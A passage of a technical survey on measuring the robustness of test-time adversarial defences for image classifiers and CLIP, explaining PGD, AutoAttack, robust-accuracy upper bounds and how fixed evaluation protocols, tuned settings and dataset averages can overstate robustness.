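# Evaluating test-time adversarial defences against adaptive white-box attacks

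## Background: test-time defences and how their robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. A test-time defence is a procedure meant to prevent such mistakes while the model is in use, for example by cleaning the input, adjusting the model to the input, or combining several predictions. To measure a defence's robustness, an evaluator attacks it and counts how many inputs the model still classifies correctly. Most of the difficulty in evaluating these defences arises because that count depends on the attack as well as the defence.

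### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. They found such changes by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The image classifier GoogLeNet labels the original "panda", but adding a pattern too faint for a viewer to notice changes the label to "gibbon".

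The pattern comes from a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method. For every pixel value, the attacker computes whether raising it would increase the model's loss (the number that measures how wrong the prediction is), and then moves the value by a small fixed amount ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This attack is untargeted, meaning any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack must produce one chosen label t. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the targeted version, which subtracts the step to lower the loss for t: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t)).

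The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an image. To define it, the evaluator must also state a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every red, green and blue value move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps at once. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate an L2 budget of 0.5 on a few pixels or spread it over all of them. The two scales do not convert directly. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, has 3,072 values, and moving each of them by 8/255 gives a change with an L2 norm of about 1.7.

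*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set the budgets that much of the field uses, which are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A budget must be small enough that no permitted change alters the true label. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier can resist.

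### Robust accuracy, and why an attack bounds it only from above

A model is robust on an image if it gives the correct label for every perturbation within the budget. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which this holds. Written out for n images, with f the classifier,

R(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

where the bracket equals 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum takes the worst result within the budget for each image, and only then does the sum average over images. A single successful perturbation is enough to turn an image's score to 0.

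Nobody can compute that minimum for a network of useful size. The exact problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note, so evaluators use an attack to search for a perturbation that fools the model. If the attack succeeds, the image is not robust, but if it fails, the image may be robust or the attack may have missed a perturbation that works. For example, if an attack fools a model on 400 of 1,000 images, the true robust accuracy is at most 60%, but how far below 60% it lies is unknown. Certification methods instead prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, though this bound is often far below the true value.

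Mądry and colleagues' published results for two of their own networks show how far the bound can move. They trained the networks on adversarial examples (adversarial training) and then attacked them with increasing effort. All rows for a given dataset use the same network and budget.

| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.3 | none | 98.8% |
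| | fast gradient sign, one step | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | none | 87.3% |
| | fast gradient sign, one step | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

An evaluator who used only the one-step attack on CIFAR-10 would have credited the network with ten percentage points of robustness it did not have. The 45.8% figure is a better estimate, but it is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

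### Projected gradient descent

PGD, the attack used in most of those rows, repeats the one-step calculation and keeps the result inside the budget. Under an L-infinity budget, it works as follows.

1. Choose a starting point, either the image itself or a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
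4. Project: put every value that has left the permitted range back at the nearest edge of that range.
5. Go back to the second step, for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Restart from a new random point, and count the image as fooled if any run succeeds.

One round is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection. With a budget of 8 brightness steps and α = 2, the settings Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a pixel value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Five upward moves would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. Under an L2 budget, the projection instead shortens the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer.

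PGD is a local search, so it can stop at a point where the loss is high but the label is still correct. It was unclear at first how much this mattered. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do significantly better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

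Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to two of its standard components, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. PGD's results depend heavily on the step size. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is the standard loss for training classifiers, shrinks as the model's confidence in the correct label approaches 100%, and it can become exactly zero in finite-precision arithmetic. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by a large constant produces such confidence without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were almost entirely zero. PGD was ineffective against the model until they divided its scores by a constant, which also left its decisions unchanged.

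### AutoAttack

To take these choices out of the evaluator's hands, Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with preset parameters:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget, checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising, and if not halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.
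- Targeted APGD-DLR, the same search with a different loss, run once for each of nine target labels. The loss (difference of logits ratio) divides one gap between the model's raw scores by another, so that multiplying all scores by a constant has no effect on it.
- Targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again with nine targets.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and works from the model's outputs, with 5,000 queries per image.

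The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image therefore counts as robust only if it withstands all four, a rule known as the per-image worst case. The attacks are deliberately diverse because Square Attack, for example, can succeed where the gradients are useless.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They presented it as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. They designed it for static models, whose inputs and parameters stay fixed at inference.

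### What test-time defences change

A test-time defence breaks that assumption. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) divides the defences that optimise something for each input into those that purify the input and those that adapt the model. ("Adaptive" here describes the defence, whereas an adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.) The survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead separates defences that update parameters during testing from those that do not. For an evaluator, it is more practical to classify defences by which part of the computation they change, because an attack has to get through that part. It may be the input, the model or its prompt, the number of views, or the decision whether to intervene.

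Many recent test-time defences protect CLIP, a vision-language model that maps pictures and captions to vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the candidate caption, such as "a photo of a cat", whose embedding is nearest to the picture's.

The best-known purification defence is DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022). It adds random noise to the incoming image, then recovers a clean image for the classifier using a diffusion model, a generative model that produces images by removing noise step by step. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's small perturbation along with fine detail, and the diffusion model then fills in plausible detail. The defence's strength is set by t∗, the timestep at which the noising stops, on a scale from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). Nie and colleagues prove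 that the distributions of clean and attacked images draw closer as the noise increases, which favours a large t∗, but noise also erases the image's content. They used a t∗ of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, 0.15 for ImageNet at 4/255, and 0.4 to 0.5 for photographs of faces at 16/255.

A counterattack also changes the input, but it uses the attacker's own technique. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), Xing, Zhao and Sebe propose test-time counterattack (TTC), which runs a few steps of PGD to push the image's embedding as far as possible from its current position. They base it on the observation that small random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image unusually little, as if the attack had trapped it in a bad region. TTC's strength depends on the counterattack budget, 4/255 in their experiments, and the number of steps, normally two. TTC has no label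 to guide it, and *ATAC* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, objects that moving the embedding away from the wrong region may not move it towards the right one.

Other defences adapt the model instead of changing the image. *R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the text prompt that CLIP compares with the image. It makes many augmented copies of the image, for instance by random cropping, keeps those on which CLIP's predictions are most certain, and tunes the prompt to make each of those predictions more certain. The number and size of the prompt updates determine the strength of the intervention.

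R-TPT also uses the copies in a weighted vote, which is a form of ensembling, another kind of defence. The simplest example of ensembling is test-time transformation ensembling (TTE), which classifies several transformed views of the image and aggregates the predictions. The number of views sets its strength. Most of R-TPT's robustness appears to come from the vote. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, attacks computed on undefended CLIP reduced CLIP's accuracy to 0.0%. A plain ensemble of views raised accuracy to 69.9%, and full R-TPT raised it to 74.2%. An earlier prompt-tuning method without protection against attacks reached 0.1%.

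Lastly, a defence may use a detection gate to decide whether to intervene on each image, because every intervention described so far can damage clean images. *TTP* (2025) pads the image with a border and measures how much its embedding shifts. Clean and attacked images shift by different amounts, and only those that look attacked are treated further. The detection threshold sets the defence's strength, which ranges from treating no images to treating all of them. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) plants a backdoor in CLIP, a hidden response that attacked images trigger strongly and clean ones weakly, and corrects only the images that trigger it strongly.

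Few published defences are purely of one kind. TTC, for example, includes a gate. It first adds random noise to the image, and if the embedding moves by 20% of its length or more, it treats the image as clean and skips the counterattack. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) changes only when an existing defence intervenes, and *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) decides for each image whether to intervene and how strongly to correct it. An evaluator of such a system must account for at least two strength settings.

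### Attack strength, defence strength and configuration

Defence strength is the setting that controls how strongly a defence intervenes, such as t∗, the counterattack budget, the number of prompt updates or views, or the threshold of a gate. Attack strength is everything that makes an attack more likely to succeed, including the perturbation budget, the number of steps, the step size, the restarts, the quality of the gradients and the averaging over any randomness in the defence. A configuration is one attack setting paired with one defence setting, and every published robust accuracy is measured under a particular configuration.

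Increasing the settings of an attack or a defence does not always make it stronger. Croce and Hein found that the loss in ordinary PGD levels off after a few steps, so a large number of steps is poor evidence of a strong attack. Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure's clean accuracy falls steadily as t∗ grows, while its robust accuracy first rises and then falls.

Nie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results vary with both the configuration and the attack. Against one attack with a budget of 8/255, raising t∗ from 0.075 to 0.1 increased robust accuracy from 77.43% to 81.40% but reduced clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02%. That attack replaced the true gradient of the purification with an approximation (BPDA) and averaged over the random noise (EOT). They also ran AutoAttack, with averaging and with gradients computed through the whole purification process. With the same architecture, budget and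 t∗ of 0.1, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 70.64%, nearly eleven points lower than under the first attack.

### Why the standard leaderboard left these defences out

RobustBench provides a common, independent evaluation for static models. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on the models submitted to its public leaderboard, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. RobustBench accepted only models that met three conditions, and most test-time defences violate at least one of them.

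The model's gradients had to be non-zero in general, because gradient-based attacks fail without a usable gradient and workarounds such as BPDA have to be tailored to each defence.

The model also had to be deterministic. A randomised model may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, which changes the definition of robust accuracy. Randomness also makes gradient estimates noisy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accepted that averaging over the randomness often helps, but cited earlier work where it was not enough.

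Finally, the model could not run an optimisation loop during inference. Computing a gradient through such a loop is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation, and attackers usually have to write a combination of losses by hand for each defence. The nine defences that Croce, Gowal and colleagues examined took between 2 and 518 times as long per prediction as the static models they were built on.

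The maintainers set all three conditions because they suspected that uncertified defences of these types often make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. They acknowledged that the restrictions might bias the leaderboard and promised to relax them if a reliable standard test appeared. The 2020 rules exclude DiffPure because it draws random noise, R-TPT because it optimises a prompt for each image, and TTC because it involves both randomness and per-image optimisation.

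Most robustness figures for these defences therefore come from their own authors, who chose their own protocols, and these differ considerably. Nie and colleagues attacked the complete defence, but on only 512 images because the attack requires so much computation. The main comparison in *FPT-Noise* (2025), a CLIP defence in the line of TTC, uses ten steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the leaderboard's budget for CIFAR-10. The attacker knows CLIP's parameters but is unaware of the defence. *Beyond False Stability* and R-TPT likewise use attacks computed on CLIP alone.

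Without a shared protocol, results from different papers are hard to compare. *ATAC* and *FPT-Noise* both report that TTE adds little robustness, but the plain ensemble in Sheng and colleagues' experiments recovered most of the lost accuracy. Their views may have been better or their attack easier, and a reader cannot tell which. When Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-evaluated the nine defences in their study with attacks fitted to each, every defence was less robust than originally reported, and four lost more than half of their claimed robust accuracy.

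## How a few fixed settings and a dataset average overstate robustness

Ranking test-time defences by their accuracy under the same attack at the same budget can give the wrong order, even if everyone follows the protocol exactly. This is because a single attack can expose nearly all the weaknesses of one defence and miss most of those of another.

### The gap between measured and true robust accuracy

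Fix a dataset and a perturbation budget. Let R(d) be the true robust accuracy of defence d, and M(a, d) the accuracy that an evaluator measures with attack setting a. The gap between them is

g(a, d) = M(a, d) − R(d) ≥ 0

The gap between measured robust accuracy and R equals the share of images for which a successful perturbation exists within the budget but the attack fails to find it. The gap cannot be negative, because every success the attack records is a real failure of the defended system. Even a defence-oblivious attack, which is computed on the static model and then tried on the defended system, therefore gives a valid upper bound on R, though possibly a very loose one. Randomised defences need a more careful definition of R, but the argument is the same.

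When an evaluator compares two defences under the same attack, the difference in their scores has two parts:

M(a, d₁) − M(a, d₂) = [R(d₁) − R(d₂)] + [g(a, d₁) − g(a, d₂)]

Measured accuracy is the true robust accuracy plus a gap, and only the true robust accuracy reflects robustness. Suppose d₁ has a true robust accuracy of 30% and a gap of 25 points, while d₂ has a true robust accuracy of 45% and a gap of 5 points. The evaluator measures 55% for d₁ and 50% for d₂, and so ranks the weaker defence first.

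A large margin does not rule this out. Measured accuracies of 80% and 40% could come from defences whose true values are 10% and 35%. To prove that d₁ is more robust, an evaluator would need a lower bound on R(d₁) that is above the upper bound on R(d₂), and an attack never provides a lower bound.

Using the same attack on every system would still rank them correctly if the gaps between measured and true robustness were roughly equal. In practice, at least four things widen the gap by different amounts for different systems. The attack may stop before it has converged, or the attacker may have tuned it on a different system. The defender may have chosen the defence's setting because it scored best against the same attack, or may have calibrated it for a single perturbation budget.

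### Attacks that stop too early

*Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, September 2026) gives a clear example from robotics. The paper concerns policies that control a simulated robot arm from camera images. An earlier paper had published an attack that places a small optimised patch in the robot's view. Jiang retrained the patch with the same batch size and number of epochs, changing only how far each optimisation step moved the pixels. The task was to pick up a can and put it in a bin, which the undefended policy managed in 98.5% of episodes without an attack.

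Jiang also tested a defence that fine-tunes the policy's image encoder so that the patch changes its output less. The last column below gives the share of the lost success rate that this defence recovered.

| Step size of the patch attack | Success, undefended | Success, fine-tuned encoder | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (published setting) | 18.5% | 54.0% | 44.4% |
| 0.0005 | 3.0% | 12.5% | 9.9% |
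| 0.0015 | 3.0% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| 0.005 | 2.5% | 9.5% | 7.3% |

The published step size was about a fifth of the size at which the attack stopped improving. The defence appears to recover almost half of the damage at the published size, but a tenth when the step size is five times as large.

Jiang also examined why the defence failed. Fine-tuning had shrunk the encoder's gradient to about 11% of its original size while leaving its direction broadly similar. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so shrinking the gradient does not change the step. The defence had made the encoder less sensitive, but this gave little protection once the attacker took adequate steps.

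All of these results come from simulation, and Jiang, the sole author, proposes a rival method. The fine-tuned encoder is also not a test-time defence, since the defender changes its weights before deployment. But the case against the published attack rests mostly on the results for the undefended policy, which the choice of defence does not affect. On a second task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, the larger steps again did more damage to the undefended policy, lowering its success rate from 70.0% to 47.5%, and cut the recovered share from 43.8% to 25.8%.

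Jiang found where the attack saturates on the undefended policy. That is a sensible minimum, but an attack that has converged on an undefended system may be far from converged on a defended one, which has a different loss surface.

### Attacks tuned on another system

More optimisation helps only if the attacker optimises the right quantity. The comparison in *ReACT-CLIP*, from August 2026, shows this by accident. It covers seven test-time defences for CLIP:

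- TTC and two other counterattack methods, DOC and MAC
- SS-TPT, which tunes the text prompt
- AOM, which averages CLIP's embeddings of several noisy copies of the image, then moves the image's own embedding towards that average and past it
- Defend-CLIP, which puts AOM's correction behind a detection gate
- ReACT-CLIP, the new defence that the paper proposes, which also chooses the noise level for each image.

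All the attacks are defence-oblivious. The main experiment uses PGD with 10 steps, and a further check, meant to be harder, uses 100. On the nine datasets common to both, at a budget of 8/255, AOM's average robust accuracy was 28.6% against 10 steps and 46.7% against 100. All seven defences scored higher against the longer attack. AOM scored 31.7% against AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks that the evaluators also ran on undefended CLIP, so AutoAttack was no harder for AOM than 10-step PGD.

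An evaluator who assumed that the 100-step attack was the stronger test would credit AOM with 18 points of robustness that it lacks under the shorter attack. The extra steps were used to raise the loss of CLIP alone, and the images that best fool CLIP may not be the ones that best survive a correction. *ReACT-CLIP* reports that the 100-step images show a larger relative change in their response to added noise. ReACT-CLIP and Defend-CLIP use this signal to decide when to intervene, so the longer attack probably made the images easier to recognise as adversarial. An attack's strength against a test-time defence therefore depends on the system the attack was built for, which is the reason to use an attacker who knows the defence.

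### Choosing the defence's setting against the test attack

Most test-time defences have at least one strength setting, and someone has to choose it. Suppose a defender tries several settings s against attack a and keeps the one with the highest measured accuracy:

s* = argmax M(a, s) = argmax [ R(s) + g(a, s) ]

Choosing the setting with the highest measured robust accuracy favours a large overestimate as much as it favours real robustness. For example, a hypothetical defence has mild, medium and strong settings with true robust accuracies of 30%, 30% and 25%. The attack overestimates these by 5, 10 and 30 percentage points, so the defender measures 35%, 40% and 55%. The defender publishes the strong setting with a claim of 55%, although it is the least robust of the three.

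Chance also inflates the reported robustness. With 1,000 test images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the best of many settings will look slightly better than it is. A defender can remove this part of the error by choosing the setting on separate images, but the systematic part remains as long as the attack stays the same.

TTC shows how much such a choice can matter. It intervenes only if random noise moves an image's embedding by less than a threshold. Xing and colleagues varied this threshold, kept TTC's other settings at their usual values, and tested it against ten steps of PGD on undefended CLIP at 1/255. The results are averages over 16 datasets.

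| Threshold | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.6% | 61.6% |
| 0.10 | 18.1% | 61.5% |
| 0.15 | 31.8% | 61.0% |
| 0.20 (chosen) | 39.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.30 | 43.9% | 54.2% |
| 0.40 | 44.5% | 47.8% |

Lowering TTC's threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 removes nearly all of its measured robustness, and a much smaller change can alter its ranking. The transformation ensemble TTE scored 33.3% under the same attack. TTC leads it by six points at a threshold of 0.2 but falls slightly behind at 0.15, though TTE's results varied by about four points between runs. A reader who sees only the result at 0.2 would attribute TTC's lead to the method itself.

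Xing and colleagues say that they selected the threshold on clean images, without reference to any attack. This is better practice than picking the threshold with the highest robust accuracy, which would have been 0.4. However, the top row of the table shows roughly how TTC performs when its gate lets most attacked images through, and an attacker who knew about the gate could still try to produce such images deliberately.

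A flawed scoring rule can make the selection even worse. *ReACT-CLIP* documents one, which it calls label leakage, in AOM and Defend-CLIP. If an evaluator attacks every test image, some will be images that CLIP already misclassified. The attack raises the loss for the true label, which pushes the embedding further from the correct class. The defence then reverses the push and overshoots, which can move the embedding into the correct class. The evaluator counts the image as robust, even though the information about its true label came from the attack.

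Without a defence, CLIP classifies 66.5% of clean images correctly, averaged over 12 datasets. When the evaluators attacked every image, including those CLIP already misclassified, and increased the correction strength, measured robust accuracy exceeded that figure at all four attack budgets. At the strongest correction, it reached 73.5% at 1/255 and 85.3% at 16/255. A defender who tuned the strength this way would always pick the largest value available. As a control, the evaluators applied the correction to the same misclassified images without attacking them first, and almost none were then classified correctly. At Defend-CLIP's published setting, the inflation was smaller, at 3.7 points for a budget of 1/255 and 4.5 points for 4/255.

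### Defences calibrated for one budget

A defender does not know how large a perturbation the attacker will use, but many published settings suit one particular budget. Xing and colleagues used two counterattack steps against attacks of 1/255 and raised the number to five when they tested 4/255. They acknowledge that the number is hard to tune when the attack's strength is unknown, and recommend at most three steps in that case. Their average of 20.6% at 4/255 therefore applies to a defender who has guessed the budget correctly.

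AOM's correction has the same problem. *ReACT-CLIP* varied the correction's noise level and found that the best level rises with the attack budget, while clean accuracy falls as the noise increases. The paper's results for Caltech101, a set of photographs of everyday objects, show how each defence performs when its configuration stays fixed and the budget changes. All figures are robust accuracy under ten-step, defence-oblivious PGD.

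| Defence | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOM | 83.2% | 74.6% | 41.7% | 20.5% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 81.3% | 82.1% | 80.1% | 80.4% |
| SS-TPT | 80.7% | 68.1% | 56.0% | 40.4% |
| Defend-CLIP | 72.1% | 71.6% | 39.0% | 17.8% |
| DOC | 65.8% | 53.0% | 17.3% | 5.9% |
| TTC | 51.8% | 37.7% | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| MAC | 48.9% | 57.4% | 38.6% | 26.4% |

Testing at one budget shows, at most, how defences rank at that budget. At 1/255, which much of the CLIP literature uses, AOM ranks first and MAC last, but at 16/255 MAC is third and AOM fourth. SS-TPT is behind Defend-CLIP at 4/255 and 17 points ahead of it at 8/255. Some of this reordering may be real, since the defence that is truly more robust at a small budget can be less robust at a larger one.

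MAC's reported 57.4% at a budget of 4/255 cannot be its true robust accuracy. Its score at 1/255 is only 48.9%, and an attacker with the larger budget can reuse every perturbation that worked at the smaller one, which would bring the 57.4% down to 48.9% or lower. ReACT-CLIP's average over all 12 datasets also rises with the budget, from 58.5% at 1/255 to 61.0% at 4/255. The paper attributes this to its gate, which is less able to distinguish weak attacks from clean images. This plausibly explains the measurement, but it also means that the fixed attack is a poor guide to what a 4/255 attacker could do.

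ReACT-CLIP's nearly flat row is the paper's main selling point, but it should be read with some caution. The defence sets its noise level by a linear formula, and its developers fitted the two coefficients to ten-step PGD at 1, 4, 8 and 16/255, the same attack and budgets as in the table. They used Caltech256 for the fitting, which is also one of the 12 test datasets. The calibration seems to carry over to other images, since excluding Caltech256 lowers the average at 8/255 only from 59.9% to 58.4%. It also carries over to larger budgets. At 24/255 and 32/255, which were not used in the fitting, the defence averages near 59%, while every rival falls below 8%. However, every attack in the paper targets undefended CLIP, so the defence has not been tested against an attack designed to break it.

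### What averages leave out

So far M has been a single percentage for a dataset, which doesn't show which images failed. That information matters when an evaluator runs more than one attack. In the following invented example, three attacks each leave 6 of 10 images correctly classified.

| Attack | Images fooled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 60% |
| C | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 60% |
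| Per-image worst case | 1 to 9 | 10% |

A defence can score 60% against each of three attacks on the same ten images, yet fail on nine of those images when an attacker can try all three. If the attacks all fooled the same four images, worst-case accuracy would be 60% instead of 10%. The results table would show three entries of 60% in both cases, so the averages can make a defence look more robust than it is.

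For a set of attacks A, the per-image worst case is

W(A, d) = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over a in A of 1[ image i is still correct under attack a ]

In the example, taking the lowest of several dataset averages gives 60%, while taking the worst result for each image and then averaging gives 10%. W is never higher than the lowest average and never lower than R, so it is at least as good an estimate of R as the lowest average is. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend taking the worst case for each image instead of the lowest average. This takes almost no extra work if the evaluator saves the outcome for every image.

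The set A should include the unmodified image, because a perturbation of zero is within any budget. Including it would also remove most of the label leakage described above. The defended system misclassifies the affected images when they are clean and gets them right only after an attack, so the worst-case rule would score them as failures. *ReACT-CLIP* achieves much the same effect by attacking only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly and passing the rest through the defence unaltered.

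Averages over datasets also hide information. With five counterattack steps, TTC lowers CLIP's clean accuracy by an average of 5.5 points over 16 datasets, but on ImageNet accuracy falls from 59.7% to 34.0%. A gain of over ten points on satellite images partly offsets that loss in the average. Another of the 16 datasets, PCAM, tests whether a model can tell if a tissue image shows cancer, and undefended CLIP scores 52.0% on it, about as well as guessing. TTC's robust accuracy there at 1/255 is 52.9%, also close to chance, yet this counts as a gain of nearly 53 points over the attacked model and contributes more than three points to the reported average gain of 36.5 points in robust accuracy.

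A higher average may also hide losses on individual datasets. At 1/255, ReACT-CLIP has the highest average of the defences in its comparison, but another defence beats it on five of the 12 datasets. TTC has a higher average than TTE at that budget but scores only 28.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with TTE's 41.4%. Raising TTC's threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 would increase its CIFAR-10 score to 50.1%, putting it ahead of TTE.

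### What a fixed protocol can support

Defenders of fixed protocols reasonably reply that if every paper designs its own attack, the results depend on how hard its authors tried, and authors have little incentive to break their own defence. A small group can also run a fixed attack, but may lack the resources to tailor one to each of seven defences at several budgets and settings. *ReACT-CLIP* keeps the defence-oblivious setting so that its figures are comparable with those of earlier papers. The shared protocol helped there because it applied the same scoring rule to every defence and removed the label leakage from all of them at once.

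The reply is right that a common test is valuable, but it does not show that the test can rank defences. The protocol produces upper bounds on robust accuracy, which are useful mostly when they are low. TTC keeps 6.6% accuracy on Caltech101 at 16/255 in the configuration tested. A better attack cannot raise that figure, so the finding that TTC is weak in that configuration stands, however crude the attack. A fixed protocol is therefore a good screening test, because it can eliminate weak defences reliably and with little compute.

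A high score means only that the defence has survived the screening. ReACT-CLIP's 40-point lead over SS-TPT at 16/255 is evidence that it withstands this particular attack much better. Whether it is more robust depends on how far each defence's score would fall against an attacker who had studied it, which the protocol does not measure. The re-evaluation by Croce, Gowal and colleagues showed that such drops can be big enough to matter.

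The problem is less severe for static models because the attack is optimised against the same system that the evaluator scores. This makes a leaderboard built on AutoAttack more defensible for them. Under a defence-oblivious protocol, the attack is optimised against the undefended model, while the evaluator scores the defended one.

Limited computation is a weaker excuse for limited testing than it seems, because an evaluator does not have to run every attack on every defence. The evaluator can screen every candidate with a fast attack, then run the slower, fitted attacks only on the few that survive and whose order is in dispute. Some improvements need little extra computation. Jiang's stronger patch needed the same number of training epochs as the published one, so the only addition was a handful of repeated runs to find the right step size. Running attacks in sequence, as AutoAttack does,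 saves further computation. If authors publish the outcome for every image along with the perturbed images, later evaluators can add their own attacks and tighten the bound without starting again.

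## Choosing an attacker who knows the defence

Evaluators can tighten the loose bound from a defence-oblivious attack by giving the attacker more knowledge of the defended system. Papers on test-time defences differ in how much knowledge they give, and sometimes use the same name for different amounts.

### What the attacker may know

Four levels of knowledge cover most published evaluations.

| The attacker has | The attacker can | Example |
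|---|---|---|
| the static model only | compute a perturbation on the undefended model and hope it survives the defence | PGD on plain CLIP |
| the static model and a rough idea of the defence | make the perturbation survive that type of processing in general | optimising through random JPEG compression without knowing the quality setting |
| the defended system's outputs, but not its gradients | try out perturbations by sending queries | Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, or RayS, which uses only the predicted label |
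| everything except the random draws | optimise against the whole defended system | PGD with gradients through the defence |

Full access is the only kind of access that includes all the others. An attacker who can query the defended system may not have the static model's weights, and vice versa.

Croce and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the details of the defence, the classifier and any auxiliary networks, but not to the state of the random number generator. A deployed defence draws fresh noise for each prediction, so no attacker could know that noise in advance.

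An attacker with full access to a defence may still do best with a method that uses little of that access. For two of the defences that Croce and colleagues studied, perturbations computed on the static model alone lowered accuracy the most. An evaluator who claims to have tested a defence against full access should therefore also run the attacks that need less computation, and score each image by the defence's worst result across all attacks.

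### Two meanings of "white-box"

A white-box attacker has full access to a model's parameters and gradients. This definition is clear for a static model, but for a test-time defence, researchers use the term to mean either full access to the static model or full access to the defended system.

Croce and colleagues use "white-box" to mean that the attacker has access to the defended system. In *ATAC*, a white-box attacker has "access to the model, its gradients, and the ground truth label", but the model is CLIP without the defence. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026), which proposes the counterattack method MAC, likewise describes an attacker with full access to CLIP's parameters.

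Other papers use different names for this attacker, who has the static model but does not know the defence. *T-VSS* (Jang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses "white-box but defense-oblivious", which makes the attacker's ignorance of the defence explicit. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses "grey-box". *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) uses "black-box", although its attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients.

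The label is therefore little help, and a reader has to work out from the experiments what the attacker could see. Some places to look:

- **The loss.** If the formula or code for the attack contains only the static model, as in *Beyond False Stability*, the attack is oblivious.
- **Reused images.** If one set of attacked images serves every defence in a table, the attacker cannot have fitted it to each of them.
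- **Cost.** An attack on the whole system has to run the defence at every step. In *ATAC*'s timings, the prompt-tuning defence R-TPT takes about 0.9 seconds per image, so 100 attack steps on 1,000 images would need at least a day. A full table of 100-step results for R-TPT on many complete test sets is probably oblivious.
- **Robust accuracy above clean accuracy.** The defence ATAC scores 91.8% on attacked CIFAR-10 images and 79.4% on clean ones. An attacker who was really trying to fool the defended system would have done better by leaving the images alone.

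### Nine defences tested with full access

The 2022 re-evaluation by Croce and colleagues is the template for this kind of test. They studied seven defences that purify the input and two that adapt the model. Three of the nine use randomness. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, except for the activation-correcting defence, which they tested at 2/255.

| How the defence works | Attack used | Reported | Re-measured | Static model alone |
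|---|---|---|---|---|
| adjusts the input to lower a self-supervised loss | APGD, with gradients averaged over intermediate purified images | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| corrects the network's internal activations | APGD with an approximate gradient (BPDA) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
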